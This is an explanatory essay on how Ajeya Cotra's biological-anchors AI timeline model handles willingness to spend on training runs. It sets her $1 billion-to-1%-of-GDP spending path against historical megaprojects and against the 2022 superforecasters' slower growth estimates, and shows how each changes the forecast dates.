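# Spending assumptions in compute-based AI timeline models and what developers actually spent

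## How compute-based models turn spending into a date

A compute-based AI timeline model is a forecast that treats computing power as the main obstacle between today's AI systems and some far more capable one. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train the more capable system, and then the year in which somebody could afford it. Usually that system is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra (2020) built the best-known model of this kind, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She quantified "transformative" as economic growth ten times faster than now, which would double the world economy about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

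Forecasts of this sort predate Cotra's. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she described how the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others in the 1990s dated human-level AI to the year when a computer as powerful as the human brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Those forecasts mostly landed between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they left out the larger cost, that of finding a program that makes such a computer behave like a brain, which is far more expensive than running the program afterwards. No hobbyist could pay for that search, so a forecaster who includes it has to guess what the richest and most determined developer would pay. That guess is the willingness to spend, the most money any developer would put into the computation for a single training run in a given year.

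### What a training run consumes

*Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. A neural network starts in a random state. Developers feed it, say, a million photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", and after each one the training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings (its parameters) to make the right answer a little more likely next time. This computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The final training run is the run that produces the model, and it excludes experiments, failed runs, staff and later use of the model. The run that used the most computation in 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros.

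Cotra estimates the FLOP for a training run that nobody has tried by multiplying three numbers: the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, the seconds of experience it takes to get one piece of feedback on the model's performance, and the number of pieces of feedback that training requires. The second number, which she calls the effective horizon length, is a fraction of a second for a model that predicts the next word and could be an hour for one that plays a puzzle through to the end. The third number rises with the number of parameters, but somewhat less than in proportion.

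Her example is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes 10¹¹ FLOP per second, an hour (3,600 seconds) per lesson, and a network of 3 billion parameters, which needs about 65 billion lessons under her scaling rule. Training would therefore take roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, that comes to $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model, since it would not be particularly valuable. Large companies had the money but no reason to spend it this way. A timeline model needs a similar assumption, for every future year, about how much companies will be willing to spend.

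### Where the requirement comes from

The training requirement is the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of a stated year, 2020 in Cotra's case. Nobody has trained such a system, so there is no record to extrapolate from directly. Cotra instead used biology, where a general intelligence already exists, to make six estimates of the computation that went into producing it or would be needed to match it.

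| Anchor | What it takes as a guide | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
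| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement above the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor, for example, starts from the estimate that a brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then multiplies by about a thousand, because the learning systems people build have so far needed much more experience than a child does. Each anchor is a distribution around its median. Cotra weights the anchors by her own judgement, and she told Filan that most of the criticism she had received was about these weights. The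 weighted anchors combine into a distribution that covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

Cotra made one more adjustment, which rests on an assumption about spending. She reasoned that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have paid for the compute and trained one. So she set the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to about zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions toward the top of that range. This moved the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that she trusted markets too much and was close to ruling out their view in advance. She partly agreed, saying that she was ruling it out, though not absolutely.

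### The affordability equation

The requirement then meets the budget. For any year, the central comparison is:

**dollars for the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gains since 2020 ≥ training requirement**

The essay *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) breaks down Cotra's model this way. The first factor is willingness to spend. The second is hardware price-performance, or how many FLOP one dollar buys; Cotra assumes that a training run achieves about a third of its chips' theoretical maximum performance. The third is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If algorithms in a later year need a tenth of the FLOP for the same result, each FLOP in that year counts as ten from 2020. The whole left-hand side is effective compute: physical FLOP multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since the base year.

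Cotra assumes that all three factors grow quickly at first and level off later. In her model, spending on one run rises from $1 billion in 2025 toward a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Once it reaches that ceiling, it grows only as fast as GDP.

The two sides of the comparison are different kinds of object. In each year the left side is a single number, because Cotra gives one best guess per year for each factor. The right side is the wide distribution in the table. The probability that training is affordable by a given year is therefore the share of the distribution that lies at or below that year's effective compute. Suppose effective compute reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That covers half of the medium-horizon anchor, most of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and only the low tails of the long-horizon and evolution anchors. As the years pass, effective compute climbs through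 the distribution and the probability climbs with it. The year in which it reaches 50% is the forecast's median date. (The actual spreadsheet is a little more complicated, since Cotra gives each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress.)

As a result, doubt about spending does not widen the forecast at all. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made the same criticism about hardware prices and algorithms, and thought the model was overconfident as a result. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his criticism with approval. Cotra also spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the three factors, by her own account as reported in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

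### Affordable and built are different things

The calculation gives the chance that somebody could pay for the training run by a certain year. Cotra uses it as a stand-in for the chance that transformative AI exists by then, and she told Filan how the two could differ.

The system could arrive later than the date when a developer can afford the compute, because the training data and environments may not be ready. Karnofsky adds that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and, perhaps hardest, some way of giving a machine an enormous number of tries at a task like doing science. The training run itself could also take a long time. Filan pointed out that 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine that does 10²⁰ per second would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or over three hundred years. Cotra replied that developers can often process something like 100,000 examples in parallel, so training need not take long for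 the low and middle anchors. She was less sure about the high ones.

Transformative AI could also arrive sooner than the model forecasts. Several specialised systems might together do the work that the model assigns to one giant system, or programmers might code some of the abilities by hand. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suggested in a 2022 explainer that the forecast be read as a soft upper bound on the date, since training one huge model with familiar methods is an unusually brute-force approach. According to the same explainer, Cotra thought the model gave too high a probability for the near future, when regulation or other bottlenecks could intervene, and too low a probability for the distant future, by which time researchers will probably have found other routes.

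This model assumes that some amount of computation within the biological range would be enough to produce transformative AI, given a few years of work with it. As Cotra said, a reader who gives that premise a 10% chance should give transformative AI this century no more than a 10% chance based on this model, regardless of spending.

### Counting in doublings

Forecasters usually describe each factor's growth by its doubling time. A doubling time of T years is equivalent to a yearly multiple of 2 to the power 1/T. In an invented example, spending doubles every two years, while hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every four. The yearly multiples are then 1.41, 1.19 and 1.19. Effective compute is the product of the three factors, so it is multiplied by 1.41 × 1.19 × 1.19, or 2.0, each year.

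There is a shorter way. A factor that doubles every two years makes half a doubling a year, and one that doubles every four years makes a quarter. Growth rates in this form simply add: ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 doubling a year. (This is what logarithms do: they turn multiplication into addition.)

Now suppose the training requirement stands 1,000 times above today's effective compute. A thousand is very nearly ten doublings, so the run becomes affordable in ten years. Errors about spending can then take two forms:

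- **The starting level is wrong.** If the largest budget today is really four times what the forecaster assumed, two of the ten doublings have already happened and the wait is eight years.
- **The growth rate is wrong.** If spending doubles every year instead of every two, the total is 1½ doublings a year and the wait is a little under seven years. If spending does not grow at all, the total is half a doubling a year and the wait is twenty.

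An error in the spending level shifts the date by the same number of years however far off the goal is, but an error in the growth rate shifts it more when the goal is further off. With a gap of twenty doublings instead of ten, the fourfold larger budget still brings the date forward by two years, while the faster growth brings it forward by nearly seven. A spending ceiling limits the effect of the growth rate, because a budget that has reached the ceiling grows only with GDP, which doubles about every 23 years at 3% annual growth.

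### Three amounts that all go by the name of spending

Comparing a spending figure with the first factor in the equation requires knowing what the figure counts. The first factor is the amortised hardware cost of a final training run, meaning the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up, plus the cost of energy. A company's total spending on research compute is larger because it also includes experiments and failed runs. Capital spending is larger still. It covers data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, whatever the company uses them for, and falls due when the company buys the equipment.

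Suppose a developer pays 160 units for a cluster of chips that will last four years, so each year of use costs 40. In the first year, the final training run occupies the whole cluster for three months, experiments and failed runs take six months, and paying customers use it for the remaining three. Leaving energy aside, capital spending is 160, research compute costs 30 including the final run, and the final run alone costs 10. Using 160 in the equation instead of 10 makes the budget sixteen times too large. That is four doublings, which in the example above moves the date from ten years away to six.

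Rental prices are closer to the input the equation requires. *Transformative AI and Compute* suggests using a cloud provider's hourly rate as a rough guide to the price of computation, but warns that this rate includes the provider's profit.

Writers do not always distinguish between these amounts. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses willingness to spend to mean money for chips and data centres. Its calculation therefore has an extra factor for the length of the training run, since the same cluster delivers more FLOP the longer it trains one model. Cotra's spending assumption covers only the final run, so her figure already includes the added cost of a longer run on the same cluster.

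## Cotra's 2020 path from $1 billion in 2025 toward 1% of GDP

Cotra extends a recent trend to assume that the cost of the most expensive final training run doubles about every six months until it reaches $1 billion in 2025. The cost then doubles about every two years and reaches $100 billion in 2040, a projection based on the finances of large technology companies. Some time later it reaches a ceiling of 1% of GDP, which is based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects and rises by an assumed 3% a year.

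Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, says she did most of her work on the report between May 2019, shortly after the release of the language model GPT-2, and July 2020, shortly after the release of GPT-3. The largest publicly documented training runs then cost a few million dollars each, so the path's starting point of $1 billion in 2025 assumed a very large increase.

### Up to 2025: doubling every six months

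Cotra started from AlphaStar's final training run, which cost roughly $1 million. She guessed that the largest run for an unreleased or proprietary model, such as the language models behind Google Assistant and Google Translate, was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's and cost $2 million to $8 million. Hadshar quotes this passage in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament. Cotra's forecasts concern the date when a developer finishes a run of a given size. She expected publication to come noticeably later, if at all, so a list of published models could understate spending.

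Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes ten doublings, or five years at one every six months. Cotra thought this pace matched the recent growth in spending and what a company like Google could afford. It was slower than the trend the AI developer OpenAI reported in 2018, with the largest runs doubling every three to four months. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* later estimated that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and July 2022, or doubled about every seven months. However, that figure covers machine learning systems in general, and Cotra needed the trend for the most expensive one.

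She also thought it "quite likely" that some developer would finish a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Going from $20 million to $80 million in a year matches the six-month doubling time, but continuing at that pace would lead to a $1 billion run before the end of 2023, ahead of her 2025 figure. A developer could therefore have reached $80 million a year late and still have met the figure for 2025.

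Cotra argued that there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even if the runs showed only promising research results or very modest commercial value. This argument supports her conservative alternative of $300 million in 2025 better than $1 billion. For the larger figure, she relied more on the trend and on the companies' ability to pay.

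Other sciences spend similar sums. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* lists $10 million to $500 million for launching a satellite, $1 billion to $3 billion for a Mars lander, and $1 billion a year for running the Large Hadron Collider. These comparisons suggest that budgets of around $1 billion would not be strange if deep learning became a field of costly experiments, but they give no reason to expect such budgets by 2025.

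*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* argues that $1 billion in 2025 is too high. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that the starting figure was a little low, but in 2022 she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was somewhat less likely than before. Epoch AI has since estimated that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### From 2025 to 2040: what a company could raise

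For the fifteen years after 2025, Cotra based her spending forecast on how much an AI company could and would spend if it had already worked up to billion-dollar training runs and saw a chance to train a transformative model. She stopped extrapolating the earlier trend, in which spending doubled every six months. Had that trend continued from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have passed $100 billion in 2028 and 1% of American GDP about a year later.

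Cotra began with the cash held by large technology companies at the end of 2019, when Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A few leaders at any of these companies could decide to put tens of billions into a sufficiently lucrative project. Apple, with over $100 billion, had not invested heavily in AI but could move into it over five to ten years.

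Cotra thought a large technology company could also borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, which tended to be about ten times its cash, or close to $1 trillion. That would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She doubted that a company could borrow much more than its full market value, especially for one risky venture. If AI kept improving, she expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy and to find borrowing easier as they did. She concluded that by about 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.

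Only part of that money would go to the final run. In 2020 Cotra estimated that a typical project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run. She expected this ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as final runs grew more expensive, because developers would have more reason to economise on everything else. She divided hundreds of billions of dollars by a ratio in that range to get about $100 billion for the final run in 2040.

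Cotra's balance-sheet ranges only loosely constrain how fast spending grows. A company with $100 billion in cash that borrows another $100 billion to $500 billion has $200 billion to $600 billion to spend. Dividing the smaller sum by 10 and the larger by 2 gives a final training run of $20 billion to $300 billion. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double every 3.5 years to reach the bottom of this range by 2040 and every 1.8 years to reach the top. Her $100 billion is a reasonable choice from the middle of the range.

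The estimate is also conditional. Cotra told Filan that she meant what people would spend if they believed they had a good shot at "some crazy AI system", even if they weren't sure of getting transformative AI. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objects that assuming such an obvious incentive makes the figure an upper bound, whereas the model calls for a median. The objection has force because the affordability calculation uses the path for every year, whether or not anyone holds that belief in that year. But the model needs the large budgets mainly when a transformative run would be within reach, and by then developers would probably have seen weaker systems that gave them reason to believe. They might still not believe it strongly enough to risk the company on a single run.

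### Two years or two and a half?

Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion over 15 years is 6.64 doublings, or one every 2.26 years. Cotra's text rounds this to "about two years", but her model uses 2.5 years as its best guess. Sources that describe her assumption give one number or the other, depending on whether they follow the text or the model.

Hadshar explains that the 2.5-year figure reflects the whole spending path, in which spending first doubles about every two years and then more slowly as it approaches the ceiling. In the spreadsheet, this input is labeled as the doubling time at the start of the period in 2025, but Cotra confirmed when reviewing Hadshar's comparison that it made sense to treat it as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

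The choice makes a visible difference by 2040. In the table below, the three middle columns start from $1 billion and double at a constant rate. The last column starts from Epoch AI's figure of $233 billion for 1% of US GDP in 2021 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.26 years | Doubling every 2.5 years | 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $260 billion |
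| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $4 billion | $300 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $22 billion | $16 billion | $350 billion |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $100 billion | $64 billion | $410 billion |

The model's value puts 2040 spending about a third below the $100 billion that Cotra argued for, and the rounded value from her text puts it 80% above. Both results are well within the range that her reasoning about company finances allows. In all three columns, spending stays below the ceiling of 1% of GDP through 2040, when a $100 billion run would be about 0.25% of GDP.

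### The ceiling

Cotra assumed that spending on computation could not grow faster than the economy forever, and looked for the largest share of GDP a country had devoted to one technological goal. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP, spread over five years. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four peak years. She concluded that spending on a single training run could reach about 1% of the largest country's GDP.

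Cotra allowed for the differences between a final training run, which might last months, and the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, which took years and included factories, laboratories and large workforces. She reasoned that transformative AI would probably be worth more than either programme, economically and strategically, and so assumed that a country might spend 1% of GDP a year on it for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole programme costs five times as much as the final run, the run costs 1% of one year's GDP.

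The next table applies the same division by five to the historical programmes.

| Programme | Total, as a share of one year's GDP | Length | Average per year | One fifth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 1.7% | 5 years | 0.34% | 0.34% |
| Apollo | 3.6% | 4 years | 0.9% | 0.72% |
| Cotra's assumed AI programme | 5% | 5 years | 1% | 1% |

Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP is higher than either precedent supports. If the final run took a fifth of the budget, it would cost 0.72% of GDP in a programme of Apollo's size and about a third of 1% in one of the Manhattan Project's size. The rest comes from Cotra's judgement that AI would be worth more than either project. The factor of five is also a judgement. Her full range of 2 to 10 would put the final run of an Apollo-sized programme between 0.36% and 1.8% of GDP, which includes her 1%.

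The ceiling of 1% of GDP applies to the amortised cost of the run, not to the price of the cluster. If the chips last four years, a run that occupies them for a full year and costs 1% of GDP needs a cluster worth 4% of GDP, which just fits in a programme of 5%. A three-month run at the same cost needs a cluster worth 16% of GDP, more than three times the whole programme. A short run at the ceiling is therefore possible only if other users pay for most of the cluster's life, whereas Apollo did not need other customers for its rockets.

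Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses the same historical analogy differently. It compares a country's total investment in computing, under a government-initiated project that pools private resources, with the share of GDP that Manhattan or Apollo took at its peak. Epoch AI estimated that such a project in the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, even with limits on electricity. Comparing whole programmes doesn't require knowing what share of the budget goes to the final run, but the affordability equation does.

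During her interview with Filan, Cotra checked her spreadsheet and found that spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2035 if it doubles every year, around 2050 if it doubles every 2.5 years, and not until 2070 if it doubles every three years. Constant doubling would get there sooner, in about 2047 for 2.5 years and 2053 for three, so growth in the spreadsheet presumably slows near the ceiling. She said spending levels off at basically a trillion dollars, starting from around $800 billion. At 3% growth, 1% of US GDP would reach $800 billion in the early 2060s and $1 trillion around 2070.

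Epoch AI reached a similar date by extrapolating the historical growth of training costs, allowing for a slowdown, to a fixed threshold of $233 billion. It estimated that a single training run would pass that threshold in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. Cotra's path passes $233 billion between 2040 and 2045, depending on the doubling time. The agreement gives her path some support, although Epoch's interval spans nearly thirty years and would also fit many other paths.

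### What a rational firm would pay

Cotra told Filan that some critics of the ceiling found a trillion-dollar training run impossible to believe, while others thought 1% of GDP was much less than it would be rational to spend on transformative AI.

One reader of the draft questioned tying the spending ceiling to US GDP, because the companies that train such models are multinational and may depend more on the world economy. The reader estimated that using world output would raise the ceiling by two or three doublings at most, which would still add four to six years of growth at a two-year doubling time. Cotra replied that she had considered this, but when she tried it she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected coordination to be weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. She kept national GDP because there were more historical cases to compare it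 with.

She agreed that a better method could start from the firm rather than from precedent. This would mean estimating how much extra wealth a transformative model would create, how much of it the developer would keep as profit, and how large the leading firm is likely to be. These estimates could then be used to calculate how much a rational firm should be willing to invest.

Cotra defines transformative AI by economic growth of about 32% a year, instead of roughly 3%. In a world economy of $85 trillion, the faster growth would add about $25 trillion of extra output in the first year. If, hypothetically, a developer kept 2% of that as profit, it would earn $500 billion that year. Even with only a one-in-five chance of success, its expected first-year profit would cover a $100 billion training run, though not the rest of the project. With the same chance of success, a developer that kept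 0.1% would have an expected first-year profit of only $5 billion. Whether the run is worth funding therefore depends mainly on the share of the gains the developer captures and its confidence of success, neither of which appears in Cotra's path.

The reader doubted that rational investment would be the right guide to spending. Some of the value Microsoft created went to global development because one of its owners became rich and gave the money away. A founder could likewise fund transformative AI for altruistic or exploratory reasons, without expecting to earn the money back on schedule, and so spend more than the expected returns would justify. Cotra accepted that spending might be irrational but thought firms were more likely to spend too little, because the technology could be more profitable than anything before it and companies might be unable to raise as much as it was worth.

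In the interview with Filan, she said she was also cautious because people are fairly risk-averse with sums this large and much of the benefit might go to society at large rather than to the firm that paid. If she were to make the report more complete, she said, she would try to pin down where loans would come from, how much lenders would approve, and how much revenue the industry was already returning to investors.

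### The dates that came out

Cotra combined this path with her assumptions about hardware and algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford the computation for transformative AI. According to Hadshar, her best guesses gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives similar probabilities of 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

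The median date was 2053 when Cotra read it out to Filan. She rounded it to 2050, as she thought the reasons for expecting transformative AI earlier than the calculation implied and the reasons for expecting it later roughly cancelled out. Her sensitivity analysis gave 2040 as the most aggressive median she found plausible and 2080 as the most conservative. For 2036, a year that mattered to Open Philanthropy's planning, Cotra recalls a bottom line of about 15%. The spreadsheet gave about 20%, and the lower figure fits her view that the model exaggerated the chances in the near future. (She moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.)

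She also tried out some changes to the spending path in the interview with Filan:

- **A higher start.** Beginning at $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the probability within five years from 3% to 10%. It made less difference later, because both paths end up at the same ceiling.
- **Faster growth.** A doubling time of one year instead of 2.5 raised the probability by 2036 from 20% to 25%, which Cotra did not consider huge.
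- **A higher ceiling.** Allowing 10% of GDP instead of 1% raised the probabilities mostly in the middle and later decades, since spending does not reach even the lower ceiling within the first fifteen years.

These effects are modest because the training requirement is so uncertain. Cotra's distribution for the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold increase in the budget is only two. By comparison, removing all algorithmic progress lowered the probability by 2036 from 20% to 12%.

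Cotra presented the trends as provisional when she released the report in September 2020, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs well. She had put most of her effort into the structure of the framework and had not yet fully incorporated the feedback she had received since July. The conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and she asked readers not to spread the key graphs on social media.

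In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra says that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress, out of the model's four main components, and did "very little research" into it. She thought her hardware price forecast was the most likely in the report to be "knowably mistaken", because the semiconductor industry publishes detailed projections and she had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert. She trusted this forecast most up to about 2040. For spending, she had worked through company accounts and historical budgets, but she had not built the model of firms' incentives that she thought the question needed.

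## The superforecasters' case for much slower spending growth

Cotra's spending path was one analyst's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected other people's estimates of some of the same quantities. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-run questions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on existential risk or a related field such as AI, nuclear weapons or climate change. The superforecasters expected the cost of the largest training run to double about every eight years, compared with every two and a half years in Cotra's model.

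The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes a four-stage process in which participants revised their forecasts with teammates and explained their reasoning, with prizes for good explanations. For long-run questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the judgements of other skilled forecasters. That gives them a reason to think hard about 2050, but it may discourage unusual views. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and Hadshar found limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

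### $35 million in 2024, $300 million in 2050

In one question, superforecasters estimated the amount spent on computation in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Each question that corresponds to an input in Cotra's model received 31 or 32 answers. The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and the medians of the forecasters' 5th and 95th percentile estimates were $10 million and $70 million.

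Hadshar used the forecasts for 2024 and 2050 to infer that spending would double every 8.4 years, which puts the largest training run in 2050 at about $300 million. The high forecasts imply a doubling every 6.7 years and a run of about $1 billion in 2050, the amount Cotra expected for 2025.

The 8.4 years is an average, and the superforecasters probably expected a few years of moderate growth followed by something close to a plateau. According to Cotra's 2023 response to the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, both superforecasters and experts expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Even at $100 million, spending would nearly triple in the six years to 2030 and then take another twenty years to triple again.

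The experts' median forecast for 2024 was only a little higher, at $60 million. Only five to seven of the experts who answered these questions specialized in AI. A reader of Planned Obsolescence noticed in the tournament's report that the experts had started much higher and come down after discussion, while the superforecasters had moved up slightly. The reader suspected groupthink among the superforecasters. On two other questions, about the arrival of advanced AI, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by about 40% during the tournament, while the spread of the AI specialists' estimates grew. This is consistent with groupthink, but estimates also converge when forecasters persuade each other with good arguments.

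### Why the largest runs might stay small

Many participants started from what a large training run cost in 2022 and applied a modest multiplier, for which they had some evidence. One team wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", and put AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing system, in the same range as PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model. GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Another team calculated that if the fast trend OpenAI reported in 2018 had continued, the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Nobody knew of a run that expensive, so the trend appeared to have ended.

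The same team also cited a note in which AI Impacts, a research group, argued that the trend could last only five or six years from 2018. By then a single run would cost $200 billion, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.

A shortage of training text looked like a second obstacle. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla and showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Larger models would need more text to be worth training, and one team concluded that there would not be enough for models above roughly 100 billion parameters. The team expected GPT-4 to be about the size of Chinchilla and developers to use less computation in the near term.

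The forecasters also had financial reasons to expect slower growth. Technology shares had fallen, and Meta and Google were cutting costs. Some forecasters doubted that larger runs would earn much profit and thought the recent spending might have been researchers showing off. Others thought companies had spent too little a few years earlier, had since caught up, and now faced diminishing returns. In that case, cheaper chips, better algorithms and reusing trained models would offset the desire for bigger systems. One team expected costs to level off after 2030 and possibly fall.

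Other arguments would hold even if total spending on AI soared. Developers might keep each experiment small by building modular systems, whose parts are trained separately and then coordinated. By 2050 they might improve long-lived models gradually instead of training new ones in a single run. There also seemed to be general agreement that a run should not last more than a few months. That would limit the cost of a run if a data centre can hold only so many chips and only so much of the work can be done in parallel.

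Modularity poses a problem for Hadshar's later use of the forecasts. A forecaster who expects developers to assemble powerful systems from many cheap runs can predict low spending on the largest run without expecting the delay that such spending would imply in Cotra's model.

### The case for faster growth

A minority reasoned as Cotra had, from company budgets and past megaprojects, and assumed that spending would climb quickly toward those amounts. Several companies with deep pockets were competing to sell AI products, and as these products earned more, companies would have more reason to pay for the next one. (The team that made this last point still had a median of only $25 million for 2024.)

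Governments could also pay. One team thought it fairly likely that a large public or international project would eventually appear, comparable to the Manhattan Project, the Large Hadron Collider or the fusion reactor ITER. It also raised the possibility of a race between the United States and China. A few forecasters thought that if AI set off explosive economic growth, the resources available for one run would have no obvious limit.

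The two groups disagreed partly about how to forecast spending. Multiplying current costs works well when costs change slowly, but it leaves out whatever might change a company's willingness to pay. Budgets and megaprojects show what a developer could afford, but not whether any developer will spend that much.

### The same forecasts inside Cotra's model

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left her training requirement as it was. The main inputs were these:

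| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the training requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The next table gives the probability that someone can afford the computation for transformative AI by each year. The fast version combines the ends of the superforecasters' ranges that make transformative AI affordable soonest, and the slow version combines the opposite ends.

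| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, fast | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, slow | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar gives the median as about 2080 instead of 2090. The later date fits the model's probabilities better, since the model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2088.

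The doubling time of spending was the largest single cause of the delay, and the price of computation was the other main cause, though their relative importance changes over time. In 2050, Cotra's budget is close to 1% of GDP, or about $550 billion, while the superforecasters' is $300 million. This is a gap of about eleven doublings, and slower hardware progress adds three or four more, so spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in physical FLOP that year.

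After 2050, Cotra's budget grows only as fast as GDP, so the gap between it and the superforecasters' spending forecast slowly narrows, while the hardware gap keeps widening. By 2075, the superforecasters' figures are lower than Cotra's by about nine doublings for spending and seven or eight for hardware. Since their median date is even later than 2075, spending cannot explain the whole forty-year delay.

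The superforecasters' optimism about algorithms did little to make up for this. Cotra's model caps the total gain from better algorithms at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. With a halving time of 1.6 years, progress reaches those caps in about 11 to 27 years, so faster progress mostly brings forward gains that the model would have included by mid-century anyway. When Hadshar lengthened the halving time to 2.7 years as a check, the results barely changed.

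The superforecasters' figures caused a similar delay in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023. This model estimates the training requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between computation and an AI model's performance, instead of from biology. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* found that the superforecasters' figures moved the median date from 2036 to 2065. Their lower forecast for spending growth was again the largest cause, closely followed by their forecast for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%. Their forecast for algorithmic progress was faster than Cotra's but slower than Epoch AI's.

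The starting level of spending made very little difference in Epoch AI's model, so an error of about $25 million in the 2024 forecast affected the date much less than the decades of slow growth that followed.

These dates are not the superforecasters' own forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, which defined transformative AI as world GDP growth above 15% in a year, their median probability for it by 2070 was 3.75%, about a tenth of what Cotra's model gives with their inputs. They would probably have rejected Cotra's training requirement too. Their answers were also inconsistent, because they gave such growth a 3% chance by 2100, lower than the chance they gave it by 2070.

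### Questions that did not quite match

The tournament's questions differed from Cotra's inputs. For hardware, the institute asked about a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra's updated 2022 estimate allowed for large companies paying a half or a third of that. For algorithms, it asked how efficiently developers could train a system to classify images, a narrow task on which Cotra expected faster progress than on transformative AI. Those forecasts also stopped at 2030, while Cotra needed a rate that would hold until 2100.

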